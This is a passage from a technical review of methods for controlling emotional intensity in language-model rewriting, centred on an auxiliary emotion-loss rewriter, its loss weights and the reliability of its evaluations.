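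Other comparisons are less clear. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, slightly above a prompted Llama 3.1 8B at 87.9, but only 51.4 against 89.1 on imitating public figures. The paper's explanation is that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't supply knowledge. Emotional tone is closer to a trait, so steering should do well on it, but Guardieiro and colleagues found the opposite. Steering did better in the examples of emotional continuations in *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), though only within a limited budget. Prompting produced no consistent shift, and full steering drifted off topic, while limited steering stayed on topic. The results may differ because of the prompts, models or steering methods, and none of these experiments required the model to preserve an existing text.

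### Setting the intensity

Asking for a stronger emotion in a prompt doesn't always produce one. When Dokme and colleagues raised the requested intensity from 1/5 to 5/5, the share of rewrites in which the classifier detected joy fell from 39.7% to 34.4% for Llama and from 76.0% to 69.0% for DeepSeek-V3. In each model, only three of the six emotions rose steadily. The loss weight, which they present as the better control, is also fairly coarse. People's intensity ratings stayed similar over a wide range of weights and rose clearly only once the exercises began to break down.

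Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2026) tested prompting, training and steering in *SENSESHIFT*. Each model had to replace one sentence in a short story with one whose sentiment matched a target between −1 (negative) and 1 (positive). Their own small model, SenseShift, fills in the missing sentence word by word, using the text on both sides. They trained it on sentences labelled by sentiment, so the user can choose a new value without retraining.

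| Method | Model | Correlation with target | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Gemma2-2B | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Prompting | gpt-oss-120B | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Steering | Gemma2-2B | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Training on sentiment labels | Gemma2-2B | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Training on sentiment labels | SenseShift, 0.4B | 0.79 | 0.20 |

Training made a huge difference for the small Gemma model, while steering made almost none. With only a prompt, the much larger gpt-oss-120B followed the order of the targets as well as SenseShift did, but it missed the exact values by more. This larger error is partly a matter of calibration. The scores come from VADER, a program that rates sentiment mainly from a word list, and the trained models had learned its scale while the prompted ones had not. The new sentence also had to fit only the story and didn't need to keep the content of the old one.

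Prompting generally improved with model size, and Masoudian and colleagues expect that stronger models may narrow the gap. None of the comparisons in this section includes a leading model of late 2026, so the low scores of prompted 8B models are weak evidence of what the leading models can do.

Training on a scale does not guarantee strong emotion. Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to respond at a requested valence and arousal. For each target they sampled several responses, measured their emotion automatically and trained the model to prefer the closer ones. They then calculated the *gain*:

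gain = change in measured emotion / change in requested emotion

The gain was 0.26 for valence and 0.13 for arousal, where 1 would mean that the model follows the request exactly. A request for the maximum valence of 1 produced an average of only 0.19, even though requested and measured valence correlated at 0.94. Correlation therefore can't show whether a model reaches the requested intensity.

Kim and Khalid trace the problem to the sampled responses, which stayed close to neutral even when the target was extreme, so training had no strong examples to reward. With more extreme targets, more samples and a higher temperature, the gain for valence rose to 0.40, but arousal barely improved. The outputs were responses rather than rewrites, and no people rated them.

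Steering offers the most direct control, and people have rated its output. When Diallo and colleagues raised the steering strength α from 0 to 0.35, the average rating on a 0-to-7 scale rose from 0.75 to 4.86 for disgust and from 0.91 to 3.10 for anger. Joy peaked at 4.63 just below the highest setting, then fell to 3.83, and surprise didn't increase at all. Because emotions respond differently, α needs separate calibration for each one.

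Language models with adjustable emotional intensity existed before today's chatbots. *Adapting a Language Model for Controlled Affective Text Generation* (Goswamy, Singh and colleagues, 2020) describes two earlier systems that influence word choice during generation. Affect-LM (2017) had an open-ended scale for four kinds of emotion, and PPLM (2020) adjusted GPT-2's internal state toward positive or negative sentiment in steps of variable size. Both produced less grammatical text as the setting rose. At a setting of 5, an angry text from Affect-LM ended in "hate hate hate hate hate". Goswamy and colleagues built a version of GPT-2 with eight emotions and a setting from 0 to 1, and added a penalty for straying too far from the model's normal word probabilities. Its text stayed grammatical at higher settings, but the emotion did not reliably get stronger. In a test with three emotions, two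 annotators recognized the intended emotion in 83% of texts at a setting of 0.4 and in 63% at the maximum.

### A short decision guide

- **For occasional rewrites, or with no access to the weights,** prompt the strongest available model. State what must stay the same, and compare two or three intensities instead of trusting the number in the request.
- **For softening a complaint,** ask for the insults to go and the anger to stay, then check for both leftover insults and excessive politeness.
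- **For thousands of similar texts, or a small model that has to run locally,** train a rewriter. If users need to adjust the intensity, include intensity labels and strong examples in the training data.
- **For gradual control over an open model,** try steering, preferably on fiction or other text where small changes of content do little harm. Test each emotion separately and compare the result with a plain instruction.
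- **For test sets and other texts with exact facts,** use a careful prompt or a trained rewriter, and budget for the content checks in either case.

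## Training a rewriter with an auxiliary emotion loss

Dokme and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B on pairs of plain and emotional exercises. For four of their five rewriters, they also used an auxiliary loss that compares the model's hidden states with the output of an emotion classifier. The method builds on the group's earlier rewriters, which learned from text pairs alone and offered no control over intensity.

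### The earlier intent translators

Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024) studied chatbots that look up web pages before answering in *Emotional RAG LLMs*. Sarcastic pages can mislead these chatbots, so the researchers trained an *intent translator* to turn such pages into neutral text first. The translator was probably added to the paper later, because *Reading with Intent* reports one with the same settings and describes the 2024 work as limited to sarcasm and prompting.

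The training data started from 370,920 Wikipedia passages, which five language models rewrote in eleven tones, including anger, envy, condescension and sarcasm. Using a randomly chosen model for each version was meant to dilute the habits of any single model. The combined output's word frequencies were closer to those of the original passages than any one model's were.

The translator is Llama 3.1-8B with low-rank adapters of rank 8. It was trained on 10,000 sentences, each in ten versions. In 90% of the examples, the target was the input sentence in another tone, and in the other 10% it was the input unchanged. The unchanged examples were meant to stabilize training and teach the model to preserve a text's tone when that tone is unknown.

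Each source text was preceded by an instruction naming the old and new tones, and the only loss was cross-entropy on the target version. This was enough to produce recognizable emotion. When the translator rewrote Reddit comments, people rated the results 3.9 out of 5 for clear emotion and 4.0 for realism, and preferred them to the untrained Llama's output for most emotions. The synthetic training passages scored lower, at 3.22 and 3.44, but they were encyclopedia articles, where strong emotion is bound to look odd. The translator also worked for embarrassment, nervousness and relief, which were not among the eleven tones.

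The translator sometimes changed the intensity of an emotion. In one example, a person writes that some group is "honestly a cult at this point" and "incredibly scary". The translator made the comment calmer and then turned it back into fear, producing a long passage about a "monstrous, soulless cult" that ends with "They're coming for us all." When people compared such round-trip versions with the human originals, they tended to pick the translator's version as the better expression of the emotion. Both papers count this as a success, but the task was to restore the original emotion, and a version more fearful than the original overshoots it. Both papers also acknowledge that because training treats an emotion as a category, changing the emotion can unintentionally change its intensity.

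### The training pairs

For *TEMPER*, the group moved from encyclopedia passages to about 10,000 short mathematics exercises. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each exercise in Ekman's six emotions, with instructions to preserve the numbers, keep mathematical words, and leave the question at the end.

Every emotional version appears in two training pairs:

- The plain exercise is the input and the emotional version the target. The instruction is "Translate this text from neutral to sadness", or to one of the other emotions.
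- The emotional version is the input and the plain exercise the target. The instruction is "Rewrite this text in a neutral tone".

The same model therefore learns both emotional rewriting and neutralization. With six emotions and two directions, 10,000 exercises would give 120,000 pairs. The reported total is 126,000, which would fit 10,500 exercises, so the 10,000 is probably rounded.

The instruction for neutralization doesn't name the source emotion, unlike those for the intent translators, so the neutralizer can be used on text whose emotion nobody has identified. However, no pair goes directly from one emotion to another, so turning an angry exercise into a joyful one takes two steps.

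Any errors in DeepSeek's rewrites carry over into the training pairs. Its prompt protects numbers and mathematical words but not other facts, and in the audit described earlier 0.71% of its rewrites contained an error. At that rate, about 450 of the 63,000 emotional training texts would be wrong. These errors do the most harm when the rewriter is learning to neutralize text. If DeepSeek wrote that somebody "earned nothing", the rewriter has to guess the sum the person actually earned.

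Some errors also remain in the benchmark built with the rewriters. One exercise is to work out how many pounds of carrots are left over when 40 restaurants each get 2 pounds from a supply of 200. The angry version gives away the answer in a demand to know what happened to "the other 120 pounds".

### The emotion teacher

The emotion teacher starts from the public DistilRoBERTa classifier, which converts a text into a hidden state of 768 numbers and then assigns one of seven labels. Hartmann (2022) lists six training datasets for the classifier in *Emotion English DistilRoBERTa-base*, including GoEmotions, the only one Dokme and colleagues name in describing its training. The datasets include tweets, Reddit comments, students' reports of their own feelings and television dialogue. All six include texts labelled as anger but only three include texts labelled as disgust, although the final training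 set was balanced to have 2,811 texts per label.

None of this material looks like a mathematics exercise. Dokme and colleagues therefore kept the classifier frozen and trained two new layers on top of it:

768 numbers → 100 numbers → 7 scores

Between the two layers, a ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. The program converts the seven scores into probabilities for the six emotions and "neutral". The new layers have only about 77,600 parameters and were trained on 72,000 emotional mathematics texts.

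The new layers reached 99.6% accuracy on texts held back from their training. The original classifier's accuracy was 66%, but Hartmann measured that on several kinds of human writing, where the emotion is often unclear, while the mathematics texts seem to come from a language model.

### The student

The rewriter is the *student*. It has low-rank adapters of rank 16 on the query and value weight matrices of every attention layer. The query matrix helps determine how much weight each earlier token gets, and the value matrix determines what information that token contributes. For Llama 3.1-8B, the adapters have about 6.8 million trainable parameters, less than 0.1% of the model's total.

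A training step for a sad rewrite goes roughly as follows:

1. The program gives the student the instruction, the plain exercise and DeepSeek's sad version. At each position in the sad version, the student has to predict the next token.
2. The program averages the student's last-layer hidden states into a single list of 4,096 numbers.
3. A trainable linear layer, the *projection*, converts this list into 100 numbers, or into seven in the simpler design.
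4. The emotion teacher supplies its own 100 or seven numbers, presumably from reading DeepSeek's version.
5. The program computes cross-entropy from the predictions and the auxiliary loss from the two sets of numbers. It then adjusts the adapters and the projection.

During training, the student always continues from DeepSeek's tokens, not its own. This is usually called *teacher forcing*, a term unrelated to the emotion teacher. After training, the rewriter no longer needs the emotion teacher or the projection, and it runs like any other language model with adapters.

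### The combined loss

The total loss is

L = L_CE + λ · L_aux

where L_CE is the cross-entropy. There are two versions of L_aux. The first, EMO7, compares seven probabilities:

L_EMO7 = T² · D_KL(softmax(s/T) ‖ softmax(t/T)), with T = 2

The letters s and t stand for the seven scores of the student and the teacher. *Softmax* turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. D_KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities p is from another set q:

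D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose that, after division by T, the teacher gives sadness a probability of 0.67, the student gives it 0.5, and both spread the rest evenly over the other labels. The divergence is then 0.061, and multiplying it by T² = 4 gives a loss of about 0.25.

T is a temperature, like the one used when a model generates text. Dividing the scores by 2 makes the probabilities less extreme, so the difference between a confident and a very confident judgement remains visible. It also makes the gradients smaller, which the factor T² compensates for.

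The second version, EMO100, uses the 100 numbers from the middle of the teacher's new layers and takes the mean squared error:

L_EMO100 = (1/100) · Σ (sᵢ − tᵢ)²

Here s and t are lists of 100 numbers. If each of the student's numbers is off by 0.5, the loss is 0.25. At λ = 0.02, the lower of the two weights that Dokme and colleagues chose for EMO100, this adds 0.005 to the total loss. Cross-entropy might be around 1 at the same point, so the auxiliary loss would be a very small part of the total.

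### What each loss changes

Training follows the *gradient*, which gives the direction and relative size of the change to each adjustable number. With cross-entropy, training raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. If the correct token is "lonely" and the student gives it a probability of 0.2, the increase is proportional to 0.8, compared with only 0.01 for a correct "5000" that already has a probability of 0.99.

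The numbers are easy to predict because the student can copy them from the input. The emotional words are harder, so on these training pairs cross-entropy probably has most of its effect on the sad words. That would explain why rewriters trained without an auxiliary loss express the target emotion so well.

The auxiliary loss works on the text as a whole. Because the projection sees only an average over all N tokens, the gradient of EMO100 for the last-layer hidden state hⱼ of any token is

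∂L_EMO100/∂hⱼ = (2 / 100N) · Pᵀ(s − t)

where P is the table of weights in the projection. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on j. The hidden state from which the student has to predict "5000" gets the same push toward sadness as the one from which it has to predict "lonely". At a low λ, cross-entropy can easily correct any harm to the numbers. At a high λ it may not be able to, which the next section takes up.

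The student can also reduce the auxiliary loss without writing any differently, in at least two ways:

- **The projection can do the work.** In a separate test, Dokme and colleagues found that a linear classifier could tell emotional exercises from other versions with 99.9% accuracy, using only the averaged last-layer states of an ordinary Llama 3.1-8B. The information is already there, and the projection has only to convert it into the teacher's format.
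- **The instruction names the emotion.** A student that has just read "from neutral to sadness" doesn't need to look at the text to produce a high score for sadness.

A loss that scored the student's own rewrites would close these loopholes, but it would be harder to build. The student would have to generate a complete text at every training step, and choosing tokens breaks the calculations through which a gradient normally passes. Dokme and colleagues' version needs little extra computation because the student already processes DeepSeek's text.

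### Seven probabilities or 100 numbers

Dokme and colleagues tried EMO100 to capture emotional intensity. They argue that seven probabilities reduce each emotion to a single number, while the 100-number representation also contains intensity, style and relations between emotions.

Part of this follows from the arithmetic. Suppose the teacher's score for sadness is ahead of every other score by g. The probability of sadness is then

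1 / (1 + 6e^(−g))

| Lead of sadness, g | Probability | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.961 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.9997 | 0.961 |

The ordinary probabilities barely differ between a mildly sad text and a despairing one with twice the lead. A temperature of 2 recovers much of the difference, so EMO7 does capture some of an emotion's strength, but the probabilities level off again at larger leads. The 100 numbers are taken before the conversion to probabilities and have no upper limit. They can also differ between texts that have the same probabilities, such as one that is sad about loneliness and another about money.

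Because the instruction names the emotion, the student can nearly match the teacher's seven probabilities from the name alone when the teacher is confident. EMO100 gives the student more to learn because its 100 numbers vary from one sad text to the next, so the name isn't enough to predict them.

It is less certain whether those variations represent intensity. Dokme and colleagues point out that all information has to pass through the 100 numbers to reach the classifier. But the new layers learned only to predict the label, which requires distinguishing sadness from fear, not mild sadness from despair. The numbers may still reflect intensity because stronger texts are easier to classify, but they may also reflect topic or length.

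The direct evidence is a pair of plots of 1,200 rewrites. In the plot based on 100 numbers, the emotions form separate clusters with some spread inside each. In the plot based on seven probabilities, they collapse into thin curves. The 100 numbers therefore contain more variation within an emotion, but showing that this variation reflects emotional intensity would require comparing positions inside a cluster with human intensity ratings.

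### Five variants

Dokme and colleagues trained five versions of the Llama rewriter. One, CE-Only, has no auxiliary loss. Two use EMO7 and two use EMO100, with one version of each pair at a low weight and the other at a higher weight (0.02 and 0.2 for EMO100).

CE-Only expresses the target emotion as reliably as EMO100 at the low weight (99.6% against 99.5%). Human judgements don't favor a particular variant either, since workers identified the emotion least often in the variant they rated emotionally richest. Both of these results rest on small samples.

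So what is the extra loss for? Dokme and colleagues give two answers.

The first is variety. The five variants phrase the same exercise differently, which gives the researchers several candidates when they build the benchmark. Of the sound versions, they keep the one that differs most from the original, and each variant supplied between 19% and 24% of the versions kept.

An even split shows that all five variants are useful, but also that none of them, including CE-Only, changes the wording much more than the others. Variety alone doesn't require an auxiliary loss. A single rewriter already produces a different text on each attempt at a temperature of 0.7, and five CE-Only models trained from different random starting points would differ too. A comparison with five such models would show whether the auxiliary losses add anything.

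The variety is also limited. In five benchmark exercises, about carrots, a classroom, tennis racquets, school points and a mass drill, all five disgusted versions begin with "Ugh" and four of the frightened ones begin with "In the suffocating silence". The variants share the same training texts, which would explain much of the repetition. But untrained Llama models also opened a disgusted version of the classroom exercise with "Ugh", so DeepSeek isn't the only source.

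The auxiliary emotion loss also makes intensity adjustable through its weight, λ. As λ increases over its full range, people's average intensity rating of the rewrites rises from 5.6 to 8.1. CE-Only has no comparable setting.

This result does not follow from the formula. L_aux is lowest when the student's numbers equal the teacher's, so if the teacher's input is DeepSeek's version, the loss rewards matching that version's sadness, not exceeding it. Raising λ increases the penalty for a mismatch without changing the target. The extra intensity could therefore be a side effect of pushing every hidden state in an emotional direction while cross-entropy, which keeps the text coherent, has less relative influence. A more direct design would label the training texts by intensity and let the user choose a level, as in the sentiment experiments described in the previous section.

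Dokme and colleagues also suggest replacing the emotion classifier with one for formality, sarcasm or politeness. The method should work for these too, but given how well CE-Only does, good pairs of texts would probably matter more than the classifier.

### The same method on Qwen and Mistral

To check that the results don't depend on Llama, Dokme and colleagues repeated the training with two other models of similar size. They used the same data and settings and compared CE-Only with EMO100 at the higher weight.

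| Model | Auxiliary loss | Target emotion detected | Numbers and quantity words kept | BERTScore, rewrite | BERTScore, after neutralization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 99.7% | 96.9% | 0.917 | 0.942 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | EMO100 | 99.4% | 99.0% | 0.924 | 0.946 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 99.2% | 98.7% | 0.916 | 0.881 |
| Mistral-7B | EMO100 | 99.1% | 98.9% | 0.923 | 0.896 |

The last two columns compare the original exercise first with the emotional rewrite and then with the neutral text made from that rewrite.

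Emotional rewriting clearly works on all three models. The auxiliary loss again has a small effect, but in an unexpected direction. With EMO100, both models stay slightly closer to the original wording and are slightly less likely to express the target emotion. Qwen also drops fewer numbers and quantity words. If its figures are based on 900 rewrites, as Llama's are, about 28 rewrites were missing one without the auxiliary loss and 9 with it.

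A modest auxiliary loss may lead the rewriter to make slightly fewer mistakes. But two training runs of the same model can differ by chance, and Mistral shows almost no gain in numbers. Testing whether the loss helps would require several runs of each version.

Neutralization depends more on the underlying model. The later check for changes of meaning removed 13.4% of the Qwen pairs and about three times that share of the Mistral pairs. Mistral's emotional rewrites can also be awkward. Its disgusted version of the exercise about a classroom with 30 boys has a "revolting ratio of boys" that "is 30", which keeps the number but turns a count into a ratio.

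### The cost of another setting

Each rewriter trained for 16 hours on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, making two passes through the pairs. At twelve pairs per update, that is about 21,000 updates. Training the five Llama rewriters and the four in the table above takes about 144 hours in total, or six days on a single processor. A university group can afford this, and DeepSeek's rewriting has to be done only once.

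Each intensity level requires training a separate set of adapters. Offering five levels therefore means storing five sets and checking each one for errors.

*EmoMind* (2026) avoids this by setting the strength when the text is written. The system produces emotional captions from brain scans, and its rewriter learns two tasks at once. In a random share of the training examples the emotion signal is off, and the rewriter has to reproduce the plain caption. In the rest the signal is on, and the target is an emotional caption. To write a new caption, the program computes the hidden states both ways and exaggerates the difference:

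H = H_off + (1 + w) · (H_on − H_off)

At w = 0 this gives the ordinary emotional caption. A larger w strengthens the emotion but preserves less of the content, and the user can change w for each caption without retraining. The method needs the examples with the signal off, because they make H_off mean "keep the text as it is". The intent translators had copying examples too, but those preserved the input's emotion, and nobody used them to adjust its strength.

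## Setting the weight of the auxiliary loss

The loss weight λ determines how much the auxiliary loss counts relative to cross-entropy. Suppose that partway through training, cross-entropy is 0.5 and the auxiliary loss is 0.1 (both values are invented). The six weights below are those Dokme and colleagues tested with EMO100, the loss that compares 100 numbers from the rewriter with 100 from the emotion teacher.

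| λ | Auxiliary term (λ × 0.1) | Relative to cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 80% |
| 100 | 10 | 20 times |
| 400 | 40 | 80 times |

The two terms are equal at λ = 0.5 / 0.1 = 5.

Strictly, the effect of each term depends on its gradient, not its size. An auxiliary loss of 40 would have no effect if no change to the adapters could reduce it. But λ multiplies the loss and its gradient by the same factor, so the table gives a fair idea of the proportions. Adam and similar optimizers, the usual choice for this kind of training, adapt the step size to the gradients, so a weight of 400 mainly changes the direction of the training steps rather than making them 400 times larger. Cross-entropy still favors correct, readable exercises, but it contributes very little to that direction when λ is very large.

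### Results at each weight

Dokme and colleagues trained a separate rewriter for each weight. Each one rewrote 100 exercises from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, in six emotions, with one attempt per rewrite. The classifier confidence and the check of numbers and quantity words cover all 600 rewrites per weight. The other columns cover only 20 rewrites per weight, for which people and the judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the intensity of the emotion from 1 to 10 and decided whether the problem was still the same.

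| λ (EMO100) | Classifier confidence | Intensity, people | Intensity, judge | Numbers kept | Same problem, judge | Same problem, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.795 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.815 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.810 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 97.7% | 90% | 98% |
| 4 | 0.799 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 98.0% | 100% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.945 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 66.5% | 10% | 83% |
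| 400 | 0.970 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 0.2% | 0% | 38% |

Between λ = 0.02 and λ = 4, a 200-fold increase in the weight, the classifier's confidence rises by 0.004, while the intensity ratings from people and from the judge both fall by 0.6. Nearly all of the increase comes at λ = 100 and λ = 400, where a third and then almost all of the rewrites have lost numbers or quantity words. These results don't support Dokme and colleagues' description of a smooth gradient from low to high intensity.

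The dip at λ = 4 may be chance. Each average covers only 20 texts, about three per emotion. If the ratings of individual texts have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.5, so a gap of 0.6 is weak evidence of a real difference. The rise to 8.1 is far too large to explain this way. The ratings are therefore good enough to show that intensity goes up at the extremes, but not to show a gradual increase below that.

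The emotion teacher's classifications follow a similar pattern. The teacher detected the target emotion in 100% of the rewrites at λ = 0.02 but only 95.8% at λ = 4, although the auxiliary loss is meant to bring the student closer to the teacher. This fits the loopholes described in the previous section, which let the student lower the auxiliary loss without changing its writing.

The table also has no row for λ = 0, so it doesn't show whether a weight of 0.02 adds any intensity. In the separate evaluation of emotional richness, the rewriter averaged 5.87 out of 10 when trained without an auxiliary loss and 6.06 when trained with λ = 0.02, so the scores barely differed.

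Classifier confidence and human ratings of intensity rise together at the extremes, mainly because both are high for incoherent texts. A list of sorrowful phrases, for example, is easy to classify as sad and to rate as intense. Dokme and colleagues argue that the rise in ratings confirms confidence as a measure of intensity. But confidence and ratings are both nearly constant among the readable rewrites, so this comparison can't show whether the classifier separates a mildly sad exercise from a very sad one.

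### The flatter results with seven probabilities

For EMO7, the loss that compares seven emotion probabilities, Dokme and colleagues multiplied each of the six weights by 2.5. The first five gave these results:

| λ (EMO7) | Classifier confidence | Intensity, people | Intensity, judge | Numbers kept | Same problem, judge | Same problem, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.820 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 98.2% | 100% | 100% |
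| 0.5 | 0.813 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 98.0% | 95% | 98% |
| 2.5 | 0.802 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.799 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 97.5% | 100% | 97% |
| 250 | 0.822 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 95.5% | 70% | 93% |

Here a 5,000-fold increase in the weight changes the human rating by 0.1. The rewrites also preserve the exercises much better. At λ = 250, 95.5% of rewrites keep the numbers intact, and even at λ = 1000 people considered 88% to be the same problem.

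The paper's explanation is that seven categories have too little capacity to control intensity. That is probably part of it, but the shape of the loss matters too. The gradient of EMO7 for each of the student's seven scores is

2 · (student's probability − teacher's probability)

so it can't exceed 2 before λ multiplies it, and it vanishes once the probabilities match. Since the student can nearly match them from the instruction alone, a weight of 250 multiplies a number near zero. With EMO100 some error remains, and a high λ magnifies it.

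The same λ therefore has a different effect with each loss. Anyone who replaces the emotion classifier or changes the number of outputs has to tune λ again.

### Between 4 and 100

The original weights jump from 4 to 100, which skips the range where rewriting starts to damage the exercises. Dokme and colleagues later trained EMO100 rewriters at weights from 10 to 80. Over this range, the share of rewrites that really changed the problem rose from 5.3% to about 39%.

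In a benchmark of 5,400 rewrites, that would be about 290 broken exercises at the lower end and 2,100 at the upper end. By comparison, the audit of the rewriters used for the benchmark found 0.12% doubtful cases. Solvers also make more errors as λ rises, even on rewrites that keep the mathematics intact (covered in a later section).

A rate of 5.3% at the lower end is consistent with the judge's perfect score at λ = 4. If 5% of rewrites were broken, a sample of 20 would contain none of them about 36% of the time. Even with a true rate of 14%, one sample in twenty would contain no broken rewrites. So the 100% at λ = 4 rules out widespread damage, but the error rate could still be high enough to spoil a test set.

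The damage probably starts late because cross-entropy pushes back harder as the damage grows. EMO100 pushes equally at every token, but the push from cross-entropy is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the student gives the correct token. The push from cross-entropy therefore grows as the student becomes less sure of a number, and training settles where the two pushes are equal.

Suppose the push against a number is 0.001 × λ. The factor is invented, but it shows the pattern for an exercise with three numbers:

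| λ | Probability of each number | All three correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.996 | 98.8% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 72.9% |
| 400 | 0.6 | 21.6% |

The real collapse was steeper, since only one of 600 rewrites at λ = 400 passed the number check. One likely reason is that the student always continued from DeepSeek's intact text during training. When it writes on its own, it continues from its own errors, so after one stray phrase it is completing a kind of text it never saw in training.

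### The chocolate exercise at six weights

Dokme and colleagues show the chocolate company exercise at every EMO100 weight, with sadness as the target. The original answer is 5,000 × $2 × 14 = $140,000.

| λ | Examples of the sad wording | Answer to the rewritten exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | "one lonely day", "a mere $2" | $140,000 |
| 0.2 | "with a heavy heart", "With a sigh" | Unclear: $140,000 or $10,000 |
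| 1 | "a lonely day", "this quiet labor" | $140,000 |
| 4 | "a lonely task", "a pitiful sum" | Most likely $10,000 |
| 100 | "a lonely sorrowful tear from the heart" | None, since there is no question |
| 400 | "a solitary sorrowful sigh" | None, since there are no numbers |

The first four versions in this series don't really support Dokme and colleagues' reading that each version is visibly more emotional than the last. The version at λ = 1 is close to the one at λ = 0.02, with the same lonely day and weary weeks, and it has fewer sad phrases than the one at λ = 0.2.

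The arithmetic also changes earlier than they suggest. At λ = 4, making the bars is "a lonely task that took one long day to complete", and the company sells "every single bar they had made" over the next two weeks. The rewrite keeps all the figures but turns the daily rate into a total, so a careful reader would conclude that the company made bars for one day and earned 5,000 × $2 = $10,000.

The version at λ = 0.2 has a milder form of the same problem. The company makes its chocolate day by day but gets only 5,000 bars from "all its efforts", which could mean 5,000 a day or 5,000 in total. Dokme and colleagues chose 0.2 as one of the two EMO100 weights for building their benchmark.

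Both errors resemble the one with the marble boxes. Maddison "once had" them full, and the chocolate company "once made" its bars. A story about something that is over sounds sadder than one about something that happens every day, so wording that makes the text sadder also tends to remove the "every day" that the calculation needs. One example can't show how common this is, but checking the numbers would miss it each time.

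At λ = 100, sad fragments alternate with sentences copied almost word for word from the original. The 5,000 bars appear twice and the $2 once, but the two weeks and the question are missing. The copying may come from the training data. Of the 126,000 training pairs, 60,000 go from neutral to emotional, 60,000 go from emotional to neutral, and 6,000 train the student to reproduce a text unchanged. These 6,000 pairs, rather than extra exercises, explain the odd total mentioned in the previous section.

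At λ = 400, the rewrite is a string of phrases about hearts, memories and a boulder, and it no longer mentions the company, the chocolate or the numbers.

### Why the checks disagree at λ = 100

At this weight, the number check passes 66.5% of the rewrites, the judge accepts 10% and people accept 83%, but these rates measure different things.

The number check passes a rewrite that copies every number and quantity word from the original, even if the rest is nonsense and the question is missing. It covers 600 rewrites, compared with 20 for the other two.

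The judge compares whole texts, so a missing question or a garbled sentence counts against the rewrite. It accepted two of the 20 rewrites, but it is strict, and GPT-4o overturned about 54% of its flags in the later experiment with higher weights. If the same share of its 18 flags here were wrong, about 41% of the rewrites would be broken, close to the 39% found at the top of the 10-to-80 range. The true figure at λ = 100 may well be higher, because a flag on badly damaged text is more likely to be correct.

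The human figure is the hardest to believe. The percentages 98, 83 and 38 can't be shares of 20 majority votes, which would always be multiples of five. They fit 59, 50 and 23 answers of "same" out of 60, with three workers judging each of the 20 texts. At λ = 400, then, workers judged a rewrite mathematically the same as the original in 23 of 60 answers, though almost none of these rewrites contained the original's numbers.

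Some workers probably answered "same" without reading closely. If that explains all 23 answers at λ = 400, and equally many workers did so at λ = 100, their answers can be taken out:

(0.833 − 0.383) / (1 − 0.383) = 0.73

Even the attentive workers would then have accepted 73% of the rewrites at λ = 100, so carelessness can't explain the whole gap between people and the judge. The rest is presumably due to different standards. A person who sees 5,000 bars at $2 each in both texts may judge the mathematics to be the same and overlook that the question is missing.

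If a large minority of workers would accept anything, the perfect human scores at low weights are also weak evidence that the rewrites are correct. At high weights, the best estimate is probably the judge's verdict after a second check.

### A procedure for choosing λ

An obvious way to start is to balance the two losses. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026), which is about statistical estimation rather than text, gives a simple rule for this. Measure both losses on one batch of data before training, calculate

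λ = m × (main loss / auxiliary loss)

and keep that value throughout. In its experiments, any multiplier m from 1 to 16 worked about equally well.

For emotional rewriting, this rule probably gives weights that are much too high. With the invented losses from the start of this section, it would put λ between 5 and 80, roughly the range in which broken rewrites rise from 5.3% to 39%. In the statistical problem, the auxiliary loss trains part of the network to estimate the same quantities as the whole network, so the two losses mostly work together. In a rewriter, a push toward sadness at every token competes with copying the numbers. The ratio is still a useful unit for comparing weights across different auxiliary losses.

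A reasonable procedure for a rewriter would be:

1. **Train a version without the auxiliary loss.** It may already be emotional enough, and without it there is no way to tell what λ contributes.
2. **Measure both losses and calculate the weight at which they are equal.** The projection starts out untrained, which inflates the auxiliary loss on the first batch, so it is better to measure after a few hundred steps.
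3. **Train three or four versions between about 1% and 100% of that weight.** Steps of a factor of three to five are small enough to avoid a gap like the one between 4 and 100.
4. **Rewrite the same exercises with every version, in every emotion, without retries.** Retries hide the failures that the comparison is meant to reveal.
5. **Decide on the highest acceptable error rate before looking at intensity.** For a test set this might be 1%, while a tool for fiction could allow far more. Use the number check first, then a judge model, and have people read the flagged rewrites as well as a random sample of the others. Finding no errors in 300 rewrites suggests a true rate below about 1%, whereas 20 rewrites can't establish anything close to that.
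6. **Compare intensity only among the versions that pass.** People should rate versions of the same exercise, because some exercises lend themselves to sadness more than others. If the difference between two versions has a standard deviation of 1.5 points from one exercise to the next, it takes about 70 exercises to detect an average difference of half a point reliably.
7. **Choose the lowest weight that gives the required intensity.** If none does, the training texts are probably too mild, and stronger examples are a better remedy than a higher λ.

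Dokme and colleagues chose weights of 0.02 and 0.2 for EMO100, and 0.05 and 0.5 for EMO7, because these preserve the content best. The procedure would lead to nearly the same choice. Their results give no reason to use a weight between 0.2 and 4, since the rewrites are no more intense in that range. Above 4, errors increase quickly. It is still unclear whether 0.02 is better than zero.

### One training run per intensity

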